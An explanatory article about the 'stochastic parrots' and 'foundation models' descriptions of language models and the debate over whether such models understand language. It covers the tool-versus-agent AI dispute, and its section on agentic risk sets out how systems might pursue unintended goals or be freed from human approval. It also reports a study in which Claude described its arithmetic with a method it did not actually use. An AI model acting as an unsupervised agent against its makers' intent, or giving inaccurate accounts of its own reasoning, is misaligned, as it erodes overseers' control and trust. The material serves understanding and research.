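# Stochastic Parrots and Foundation Models: Language Models Described as Mere Tools

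## What were the two descriptions, and what dispute did they enter?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next piece of it. These programs run today's chatbots and coding assistants. Two descriptions of them, "stochastic parrots" and "foundation models", became standard in 2021, before most people had used such a program.

The first description, "stochastic parrot", appeared in a paper presented in March 2021 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned of the risks of building ever larger language models, and described such a model as a system that stitches word forms together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were at the University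 of Washington. Timnit Gebru listed her affiliation as Black in AI, an organisation of Black researchers in the field. The fourth author, "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", was a transparent pseudonym for the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell.

In August 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) proposed the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. The word "foundation" was meant to convey that such models are central to what others build but unfinished in themselves. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published the report, which lists more than a hundred authors.

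Many readers found in both texts an answer to the worry that machines might act on their own against people's wishes, though neither text is mainly about that. They reasoned that a parrot has no plans and a foundation does nothing until somebody builds on it, so a language model described either way is a tool. This reading was plausible because it fitted how engineers trained language models and what people did with them in 2021. It also fitted one side of an argument about tools and agents that had begun nine years earlier.

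### Training by prediction

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares that forecast with the token that really did come next, and then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that the real token would have received a little more probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

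L = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens)

The sum is over the tokens of the text, and the logarithm is natural. For the text "The sandwich contains peanut butter", if the model gives "butter" a probability of 0.9 after "The sandwich contains peanut", the loss on that token is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.693, and at 0.01, where the model puts nearly all the probability on other tokens, it would be about 4.6.

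To produce text, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. "Stochastic", which means governed by probability, fairly describes this procedure. Such models work from left to right, whereas Google's BERT, the model most researchers were using around 2019, learned to restore a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Bender and colleagues count both kinds as language models.

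The formula contains no term for truth, usefulness or anything that happens in the world after the text appears, which is the plainest technical reason to think of a language model as having no aims. But the formula also scores forecasts the same way however the model arrives at them. If doing arithmetic is the best way to forecast what follows "48 plus 76 is", then training favours parameters that do arithmetic.

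### What GPT-3 could do

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) presented GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from the web. It had 175 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. The main novelty was that GPT-3 could often do a particular job from its input alone, whereas developers had usually needed to train earlier language models further on thousands of labelled examples of the job. A user typed an instruction, perhaps with some worked examples, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its parameters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the method by its now standard names, in-context learning or prompting, and classes it as zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot according to the number of examples in the input.

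Given examples in its input, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and a tenth of five-digit ones. Memorization is a poor explanation for this, because Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, in two common formats, and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers also reflected mistakes a schoolchild might make, such as failing to carry a one. On multiple-choice analogies once used in American college admissions tests, GPT-3 scored 65.2%, against an average of 57% for applicants. People asked whether a human or a machine had written short news articles were right about GPT-3's articles 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

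The failures were just as striking. GPT-3 contradicted itself over long passages and could not reverse the letters of a word. It did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. People could cite the same paper to call the model a brilliant mimic or a machine that had begun to reason.

In 2021, hardly anyone used such a model as an assistant, and ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. Bender and colleagues recount that language models had for decades been parts of other systems. A speech recogniser, for example, would propose several transcriptions, and the language model would help pick the likeliest. BERT similarly supplied one of many signals in Google Search. Bommasani and colleagues observed that most of what the public knew about these models came from academic papers, demonstrations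 and leaderboards. One of the few new products was Copilot, which suggested code to programmers. Readers at the time therefore pictured a language model as something that scored or completed a piece of text and then stopped.

### Tool AI and agent AI

People concerned about advanced AI already had a word, "tool", for systems that answer and then stop. It came from one of their critics, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He had looked at the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the danger of AI far more intelligent than people. As he understood the institute's case, such a machine would have a utility function (a measure of how good each outcome is), would reshape the world to maximise it, and would be a catastrophe unless the function closely matched human values.

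Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, objected that the argument assumed an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores them and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can ask for another, and no part of the program benefits from tricking the user. He then wrote the difference between an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes A, while a tool reports the calculation to the user, including what A is, its probable effects and which alternatives also scored well.

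In Karnofsky's account, a tool can have any level of intelligence. It may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he thought it was a category error to say that a tool wants anything, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people. He also thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because practically all existing software could run that way.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument holds only if programmers can separate the calculating step from the acting step, as they can in a route planner. A language model resembles a tool in that it only produces text, and people decide what to do with that text. But it has no explicit step in which it scores actions against a known P, so it doesn't provide the transparent report that was supposed to make tools safe.

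In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, relabelled the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". The label shifts attention from who executes the plan to the planning itself. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why that might matter. Driving directions are easy to judge, but if people follow a long, complicated plan they don't understand, carrying out every step themselves gives them very little protection. Another commenter, a system administrator, described first writing a script that answers a question, then letting it act with as little supervision as possible once its answers are reliable.

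The writer Gwern Branwen turned that last observation into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The title is a joke about incentives, since users are the ones who want agents. Branwen gives two reasons why users will get them.

One reason is economic. If a human has to approve each of a trading system's decisions, and this takes half the system's time, better software can at most double its speed. As the software improves, the human holds the system back more. Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", played with computer help. At first grandmasters chose the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

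Branwen also argues that acting makes a system smarter, because a program that can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more than one given a fixed data set. This is weaker as an argument about danger. Branwen counts even a network's weighting of some parts of its input above others as "action", and a system can do a great deal of that without steering anything in the outside world. The economic argument does not rely on this broad definition. It is a forecast that people will turn tools into agents, which does not contradict Karnofsky on what a tool is.

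Karnofsky had encountered a version of the forecast, in which rival teams build agents in a race for power. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do so would also ignore the institute's safety theories, and that the remedy was security measures to stop such launches. This is a reasonable reply to the institute, but it is much less comforting to anyone hoping that the existence of safe tools settles the matter, because he concedes that somebody may build the agent anyway.

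### Why the worry attached to reinforcement learning

The dispute is only about what can be called "agentic risk," the risk that an AI system does harm by pursuing goals its makers or users did not intend. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* distinguishes the danger of an extremely powerful AI agent whose values conflict with humanity's interests from the danger that people use AI as a weapon or an instrument of social control. A biased hiring program and a forger with a good text generator both do harm, but neither is a case of agentic risk. Most of the harms that concerned Bender and colleagues are of these other kinds.

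Before 2020, people who discussed agentic risk usually had reinforcement learning in mind. A reinforcement learning system takes actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. This closely fits the worry because the system is trained to increase an explicit quantity, its actions change its surroundings, and trial and error can turn up strategies that no human demonstrated. If the designers choose the wrong reward, the system may become very good at something they didn't want.

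*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, to contrast training by prediction with reinforcement learning. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players well by predicting the moves in a collection of their games. It then played against itself, with victory as the reward, and this second phase took it from professional strength to beyond any human.

A language model of 2020 had been through only the equivalent of the first phase. Its training text was fixed in advance, so its predictions could not change what came next in that text. It counted as a tool under the usual classification of AI systems.

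There were already two reasons to doubt that it would stay there. Branwen had long seen a risk that a clever enough tool might contain planning of its own. Branwen later added that this risk had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 showed how well a model trained only on stored text could imitate agents. Much of that text was written by people trying to get something done. GPT-3 did not settle whether imitating an agent amounts to being one.

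The other reason came from GPT-3's developers, whose model did the most to prompt both descriptions. Ten months before the parrots paper appeared, Brown and colleagues suggested in their section on limitations that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better understood as "taking goal-directed actions rather than just making predictions". They expected pure prediction to run into limits and listed promising ways forward that might make later models more like agents, including learning the objective from humans and further training by reinforcement learning.

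The two descriptions entered a dispute with established sides, and it was easy to read them as support for the side that saw AI systems as tools. But to conclude from either description that these systems could not become dangerous agents, a reader must also assume that a system which understands nothing can have no goals, and that if the trained model has no goals, nothing people build from it will have any either.

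## Can a system trained only on text understand it?

The most careful defence of the claim that language models understand nothing appeared in July 2020, eight months before the parrots paper gave the claim a slogan. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued that a system trained only on the observable form of language cannot, even in principle, learn what the language means (Bender and Koller, 2020). They were objecting to hype from researchers and journalists, who kept writing that BERT "understands" sentences when, in Bender and Koller's view, nobody had justified using that word.

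### The argument from form

Form, in their terms, is anything observable in language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the tongue or the hands. Meaning links form to something outside language. People speak in order to achieve something, such as passing on a fact, getting a window opened or just being sociable, and Bender and Koller call this the communicative intent. Meaning is then a relation

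M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) such that people can use expression e to evoke intent i. To understand an expression is to recover i from e.

Listeners do this using conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across contexts. One of Bender and Koller's examples is the advice "Never ask two China trips to the same party". A listener who knows English can tell that "China trips" means journeys to China, but must use what they know about parties and the speaker to work out that the "trips" are people who have recently been there. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects this to a distinction, from the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice, between what a sentence means in the language and what a speaker means by it.

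Bender and Koller argue that a language model's training data consist of expressions, without intents or conventional meanings, so the model never sees an example of the link it would have to learn. Extra text doesn't help, in their view, because it only adds more expressions. They compare this to training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They agree that this test is ridiculous because the training data leave out what it requires, and they think ordinary text leaves out meaning in the same way.

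Their conclusion is narrower than it is often taken to be. It applies to language models, which they define as systems trained only to predict strings, and not to systems trained on text that people have labelled for meaning. They think large language models may become part of a system that does understand. They also accept that a model like BERT learns "something about meaning", a useful but incomplete reflection of it.

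If meaning is a link between language and something outside it, text does not display that link, but a learner might still be able to work it out from text. To rule this out, Bender and Koller need a further premise, that text contains too little evidence of people's intents for anyone to reconstruct those intents. They use a story about an octopus to make this premise plausible.

### The octopus and the bear

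Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot visit or see either island, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and in time can predict accurately how B will answer A. O also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and may be interchangeable. But O has never seen the things A and B talk about, so it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

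One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, since its purpose is mostly social and it only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similarly worded messages with praise, so O sends "Cool idea, great job!" and A is satisfied. Bender and Koller say that A supplied all the meaning in this reply. People who write English sentences usually mean something by them, so A reads the reply as if O did too.

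Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon. O can't help, because answering requires connecting words to real sticks and a real bear, and then thinking inventively. O would fail the Turing test here, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, but the bear kills A before A can notice anything wrong.

Bender and Koller stipulate that O has no link between words and things, and predict that this must sooner or later show in O's messages. They argue that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would need to memorise infinitely many message-reply pairs. That follows only if O must either memorise or understand. O might also learn general rules from a large enough correspondence, and those rules would cover messages that nobody has sent before. If O had read thousands of accounts of people fending off animals,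 it could give A quite good advice, which would work whether or not O could recognise a stick.

Bender and Koller tried A's plea for help with the bear on GPT-2. One continuation recommended punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. They also gave it "Three plus five equals", and it answered seven, six, ten and five. They predicted that this sort of problem was beyond GPT-2 and said they would argue that it was beyond any pure language model. The prediction was out of date when the paper appeared, because GPT-3, also a pure language model, could already add two-digit numbers. This doesn't refute their definition of meaning, but it suggests that inferring limits on behaviour from that definition is unreliable.

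### How much can text give away?

Bender and Koller already knew of one gap in their argument. The Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check whether other code gives the right output. A unit test in effect records an input together with its result. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could exploit this only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret unit tests. It is hard to see why, since the tests are part of the training text, and a model that can work out the result of a piece of code will predict the end of a test better than a model that can't.

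Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far clues of this kind could take a perfect learner. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, which is the text around it. The learner may consult an oracle, a black box that answers one kind of question:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

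The oracle stands in for an unlimited supply of assertions in text, such as code asserting that x equals 3 or an English sentence asserting that this cat is the one Mary owns. The learner can ask the oracle finitely many questions and must then turn each expression into a representation. It succeeds if another program, with no access to the oracle, can always determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

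Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as 2 + 6 always has the value 8 in arithmetic. They prove that the learner can always succeed with such languages. To represent an expression e, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one the oracle identifies as equal to e, and uses that string's position in the order. Two expressions therefore receive the same number exactly when they have the same value.

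Problems arise when an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small Python-based languages that differ only in a hidden number m, which may be infinite. Each program contains a number n and checks whether n is less than m. The learner has to work out when this check has the same value as "True".

If m is infinite, the two always match, so the oracle returns 1 every time. Suppose the learner stops after querying finitely many values of n, the largest of which is N. If m had been N + 1, the oracle would have returned the same answers, and the learner would have formed the same representations. Yet for every n above N, the check is true in one language and false in the other. The learner must therefore be wrong about at least one of the two languages, however many queries it makes before stopping.

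The proof is sound, but it sets a demanding standard. A learner that was right about every number up to a billion would still fail, and so would a person who had only such examples. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find m quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold there.

Their positive result shows that, for some languages, text in which people mostly assert true things can reveal which expressions share a value, but not what that value is. A learner could correctly group every sum by value without ever having counted anything, and Bender and Koller would still say that it had not connected language to the world.

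### Rival accounts of understanding

Whether such a learner understands arithmetic depends on what understanding is. Bender and Koller adopt a working definition, and Bommasani and colleagues devoted a section of the Stanford report to the alternatives. For an internalist, understanding language means calling up the right internal representations in response to it. For a referentialist, it means being in a position to know what would make sentences true, which requires a connection between words and things. A pragmatist thinks neither of these is fundamental, and that anyone reliably disposed to use language in the right way understands it.

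The choice affects what would count as evidence. A pragmatist can accept behaviour alone, but internalists and referentialists need researchers to examine the representations inside the system, because a crude system may pass any finite set of tests. Bommasani and colleagues read the octopus story as a mixture of views, in which O's inability to refer guarantees that O will eventually use words wrongly.

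"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" concluded that scepticism about future models "may be premature". The paper considered it far from obvious that a foundation model could come to understand language, but found no definitive reason why it could not. Much of this openness came from considering kinds of data that O, the octopus in the thought experiment, lacked. If the cable had also carried pictures, sound and sensor readings from the islands, O could have learned which words go with which of these, and the remaining obstacle might have been getting enough data.

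In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the DeepMind researcher Felix Hill posed a more direct challenge by denying that reference gives words their meaning. They point out that people understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", though neither picks out an object. Even a concrete word like "stamp" is hard to explain by reference. A country could issue postage stamps made of glass or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. On this account, people can recognise each of these as a stamp, without having considered them all in advance, because they know the concept's role, which is that someone pays for the thing and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. Philosophers call this conceptual role theory, and it places the meaning of a concept mainly in its relations to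 other concepts.

Text might plausibly teach relations of this kind. People's concepts shaped the text, so a learner can work backwards from text to concepts, much as physicists inferred gravity from the movements of the moon. Piantadosi and Hill mention that researchers had aligned the word representations of models trained on different languages well enough to translate between them, without telling the models which words corresponded. Bender and Koller had also discussed this line of research. They admitted that if such translation became as accurate as translation learned from paired texts, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested that perhaps accurate translation does not require understanding. That reply is consistent, but the more tasks a system can do without "understanding" in this sense, the less useful the lack of it is for predicting what the system will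 be able to do.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. They agree that the octopus is missing some of the other parts, such as what things look like, and they don't claim it could find a coconut. They compare it to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew its chemical composition. Bender and Koller would object that relations among concepts are only a deeper kind of form unless something connects them to the world. The disagreement is partly about how to define a word, and experiments can't settle it.

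Another reply is that meaning needs reference, but each speaker does not have to establish it personally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on language models, attributes this view to Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has long used the name. A model trained on that community's writing might inherit reference in much the same way, though whether a program can belong to a linguistic community in the relevant sense is open to debate. In a 2022 survey that the overview cites, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

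### Reading and altering a board

Experiments can address at least the internalists' question, which is whether training on sequences of symbols produces internal representations of what the symbols describe, or only a long list of which symbols tend to follow which. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in a world small enough to check completely, the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

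Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "E3" and "D6", with no board and no rules. Its preferred next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93.29% before training. Othello has four possible opening moves, and to rule out memorization, they trained another copy without the games that begin with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

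They then trained a probe, a small separate program that identifies some fact from a network's internal activity, to classify each square as empty, black or white. At best it misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. They then checked whether the model predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They tested 1,000 positions that can arise in play and 1,000 that cannot. Had the change made no difference, the model's predictions would have averaged about 2.7 errors per position in the first set and 2.6 in the second. The actual averages were 0.12 and 0.06. The model was using its internal board to predict moves,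 even for positions that no legal game could have produced.

Li and colleagues thought that the model stored the board in a complicated, nonlinear form, since simpler probes had done badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a closely related representation that is linear. This strengthens the evidence that the model itself represents the board, because a simple probe has less capacity to work out the board on its own.

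This is strong evidence that training on sequences can yield more than surface statistics, and it supports the view that such a system can understand in the internalist's sense. A referentialist can still object that nothing connects the internal board to a physical one. Othello is also unusually easy to learn this way because its rules are few and exact and the list of moves fully determines the board, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of what is going on around the writer.

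### Writing towards a rhyme

By 2025 a team at Anthropic had attempted something similar with the company's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team built a more readable stand-in for part of the model. It consists of 30 million "features", many of which become active for one recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or a rhyming sound. The team traced how the features influenced one another, then tested the resulting account by turning features up or down in the original model.

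In one of their cases, the model followed a first line of verse about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model could do this. It could improvise, generating words one at a time and choosing a rhyme only at the last position, or it could choose "rabbit" in advance and generate words that lead up to it.

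The Anthropic team found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the last word and the words leading up to it. When the team artificially activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated, perhaps because their stand-in for the model had missed some, or because the model does not always plan.

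The same study contains evidence of reasoning in steps. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin", and when the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The study also contains an example of parroting. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and found its last digit along another. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, and seems to have been imitating explanations in its training text rather than describing the calculation it had performed.

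Results differ on how common planning is in other models, partly because researchers define it differently. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes a later word and also shapes the words before it to fit. They tested Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and did worse when Hanna and Ameisen switched off features for the coming word. In rhyming couplets, however, even the largest model seldom planned far ahead. Altering its rhyme features often changed the rhyme, but the words leading up to it did not suit the new rhyme any better.

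Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a model can contain information that has little effect on its output. In the larger models of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the internal activity at the line break. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The largest Qwen and Llama models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, barely responded and still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports much more widespread implicit planning, using its own measures on 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with mechanisms that resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

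Language models therefore do plan in verse, but inconsistently, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size. Results from models this small don't establish a limit for the much larger ones that companies now sell. The evidence again bears mainly on internalism, but it is also somewhat relevant to communicative intent. Piantadosi and Hill guessed in 2022 that language models plan in some implicit way, and counted such planning as one sense of "intention". But arranging a line so that it can end in "rabbit" is very different from trying to get a reader to believe or do something, and whether such planning involves a goal is a separate question.

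### Following the rules of an invented language

In September 2026, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues at the University of Vermont challenged the parrot description in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by testing only how models behave. They described invented languages to several models in plain English and asked for text in those languages, without giving any examples. The rules required output that would be very improbable in ordinary text. A system that only continued familiar surface patterns should therefore fail, because those patterns would often lead to the wrong answer.

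They ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model and a Qwen model, using Qwen both with and without written reasoning before its answer. One task used letter pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, the listed pairs made up a median of 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's output. When the prompt presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the figure was 57%. Both prompts contained the pairs, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference. In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb. When the instructions also said that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, every model's verb pairs became less similar.

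Translation was much harder. The hardest version combined about 17 rules, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with written reasoning had a median score of 0.6455 and sometimes matched the answer key exactly. GPT-4o came next with 0.0615, while OLMo and Llama scored zero.

For a pragmatist, these results are direct evidence of understanding, since using words according to newly stated rules is a large part of using language properly. They also suggest, less directly, that the models form representations of what an instruction requires. They don't test reference, because every task begins and ends in text. Zimmerman and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" and do not claim that the models understand as people do.

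Two things limit what the study shows about the original argument. First, the hypothesis it refutes, that surface patterns alone explain what models do, is the popular version of the stochastic parrot argument. Bender and Koller had already allowed that models learn some reflection of meaning. Second, the Llama model gave the weakest results, and it was the only model tested that had no further training after learning to predict text, which makes it the closest to a language model in Bender and Koller's sense. With the rare letter pairs, its output when told to use them was not reliably different from its output when the prompt only listed them.

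### When the training data include pictures

Most leading models, unlike the octopus, no longer learn from text alone. Developers also train them on images, and then on people's judgements of their answers. Bender and Koller accepted in 2020 that a system could learn some meaning from pictures, or from records of which utterances succeeded, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. A model trained on captioned photographs can pick out the coconut in a set of pictures, which is close to the test they said the octopus would fail.

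In 2026 Bender replied that models trained on images and text may meet her definition, but only in an "extremely thin" way. The 2020 paper's discussion of children suggests that meeting it more fully would involve shared attention. Toddlers learn an object's name when they and an adult are both attending to it and both know that they are, but they don't learn it from someone speaking behind a screen. A captioned image supplies the object and its name without shared attention.

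The reply does not affect the argument about systems trained only on text. But it makes understanding a matter of degree for the models people use now, and no argument from definitions can settle how much a given model understands.

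## What did the stochastic parrots paper say, and what did it leave out?

The stochastic parrots paper made famous the claim that language models understand nothing, but little of the paper is about that claim. Bender and colleagues were writing for researchers in natural language processing, and their main question was whether the benefits of ever larger models outweigh the drawbacks. Apart from the title, the phrase "stochastic parrot" first appears in the sixth of eight sections. The paper reports no experiments of its own, and Bender called it a survey and position paper in a September 2022 talk about it.

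"Larger" refers to both the number of parameters in a model and the amount of text developers train it on. The paper's list of recent models runs from BERT, with 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of text, to Google's Switch-C of 2021, with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes.

### Energy, data and benchmarks

Bender and colleagues argue that, at this scale, researchers should consider the environmental impact first. They cite a 2019 study in which Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year.

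That procedure was unusual because it included neural architecture search, in which software tries out many designs for a network. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives the same study's estimate of 1,438 pounds, or about two-thirds of a tonne, for training a version of BERT once. That is less than a four-hundredth of the larger figure. The parrots paper mentions the architecture search, but a reader who misses this will badly overestimate the emissions from training an ordinary language model in 2019. Neither figure is much help in estimating emissions for GPT-3, which has about 500 times as many parameters as BERT.

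The argument about who is harmed does not depend on the exact figure. People in the Maldives may lose their islands to rising seas, and nobody was building large models in their language, Dhivehi. The expense also means that few universities can compete. Strubell and colleagues estimated that using architecture search to gain 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, added about $150,000 to the computing bill.

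The next and most detailed part of the paper is about training text. Bender and colleagues find that some people are left out at each step from writer to data set, so even a very large sample of the web doesn't represent everybody, as developers tended to assume it would. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of American Reddit users were men. For GPT-3, it selected web pages resembling those in GPT-2's collection. The makers of another large data set threw out every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. This removed pornography, but it must also have removed pages where LGBTQ people write about their own lives.

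Fixing the problem afterwards is difficult. Automatic toxicity detectors sometimes give a sentence a worse score just because it names a particular group. Tests for bias find only the kinds their designers thought to look for. Social movements change how people talk, and a model trained on older text will keep reproducing the older usage. The authors call this "value-lock". They therefore propose setting aside money for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that money will cover. Bender later gave this rule as the answer to "How big is too big?"

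"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" then turns to wasted research effort. About 26% of the papers its authors sampled from three leading conferences cited BERT, and many researchers were measuring how well such models did on tests of "language understanding". The paper says that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do these tasks.

The paper gives two reasons to think that language models don't understand language. First, when researchers altered some of the tests to remove spurious cues (accidental patterns that give away the right answer), they found that the models had been relying on them. Second, the paper cites Bender and Koller's argument from form. The altered tests are good evidence that some models of the time got high scores for the wrong reasons, but they can't rule out understanding in future models. Only Bender and Koller's argument is general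 enough to do that, and it depends on a disputed definition of meaning.

### Coherence "in the eye of the beholder"

Section 6.1, which introduces the parrot, begins with GPT-3's ability to stay on topic for paragraphs. Given a prompt about the Russian mercenary group Wagner, the model had produced further questions and answers, including a detailed biography of the group's commander. This is a difficulty for the paper, which has to explain why the text reads so well if the model understood none of it.

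Bender and colleagues answer that readers supply the coherence. When two people talk, they rely on common ground that both know they share. Each has something to get across and keeps track of what the other is likely to be thinking. Listeners use all of this to work out what speakers mean but do not say. Readers do the same with writers they will never meet, forming a partial picture of the writer and what the writer took for granted. They cannot easily stop when the words come from a program. If nobody meant anything by the text, the meaning readers find in it is an illusion they have created themselves.

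This account convincingly explains why fluent text is poor evidence of a mind. It does not show that there is no mind, since readers would fill in the gaps whether or not there was one. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" goes on to deny that a language model's text is grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. That denial needs a separate reason, and the paper gives a short one, which is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine is unable to do so.

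The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, went through this passage sentence by sentence as a sympathetic reader and still found parts of it hard to accept. He notes that the reason it gives is easy to rebut, because much of the text on the internet is people sharing thoughts with a listener. He answers that the data preserve the form of those exchanges but not the intent behind them. This repeats Bender and Koller's argument and is open to the same reply, that a learner might infer intent from form.

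The three denials have not held up equally well. The denial of intent is the most secure, because no experiment described so far shows a model trying to convey anything. The denial of "any model of the world" was too strong as a claim about what prediction can produce. Othello-GPT's internal board is a counterexample, although a board game is much simpler than the real world. Salvaggio finds the denial of a model of the reader the hardest to accept. Companies now train their models on people's ratings of answers, which adjusts the text to an imagined reader. This training puts some pressure on a model to represent what readers want, whether or not the model cares about them.

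In a famous sentence, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" then describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it ..." in its training data. The paper calls the model a "parrot" because it does this without reference to meaning.

Some of the wording goes further than the paper's argument about meaning requires. "Haphazardly" is an odd word for a procedure that follows finely tuned probabilities, and "stitching together" suggests that the model assembles remembered pieces of text. GPT-3 could already do sums that were almost entirely absent from its training text, which doesn't fit that description well. But these words also make the sentence memorable, and many people have taken the phrase "stochastic parrot" to mean that a language model can only repeat what it has read.

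### Footnote 22

Developers can place a language model inside a larger system that steers its output towards a chosen style or topic, which researchers call controlled generation. In a footnote to this passage, Bender and colleagues say that this steering is not the same as communicative intent, although it might look like it because the system produces text to order. They suggest that one way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

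This is a strange test of intent, because a swindler accepts no responsibility for the truth but certainly intends to communicate. And if a court made a company answer for everything its chatbot told customers, the chatbot's text would pass the test without any change to the program. The footnote's test is really about whether someone is accountable for the words. Accountability matters a great deal to the paper's argument, which traces most of the harms of synthetic text to its entering conversations with nobody answerable for it.

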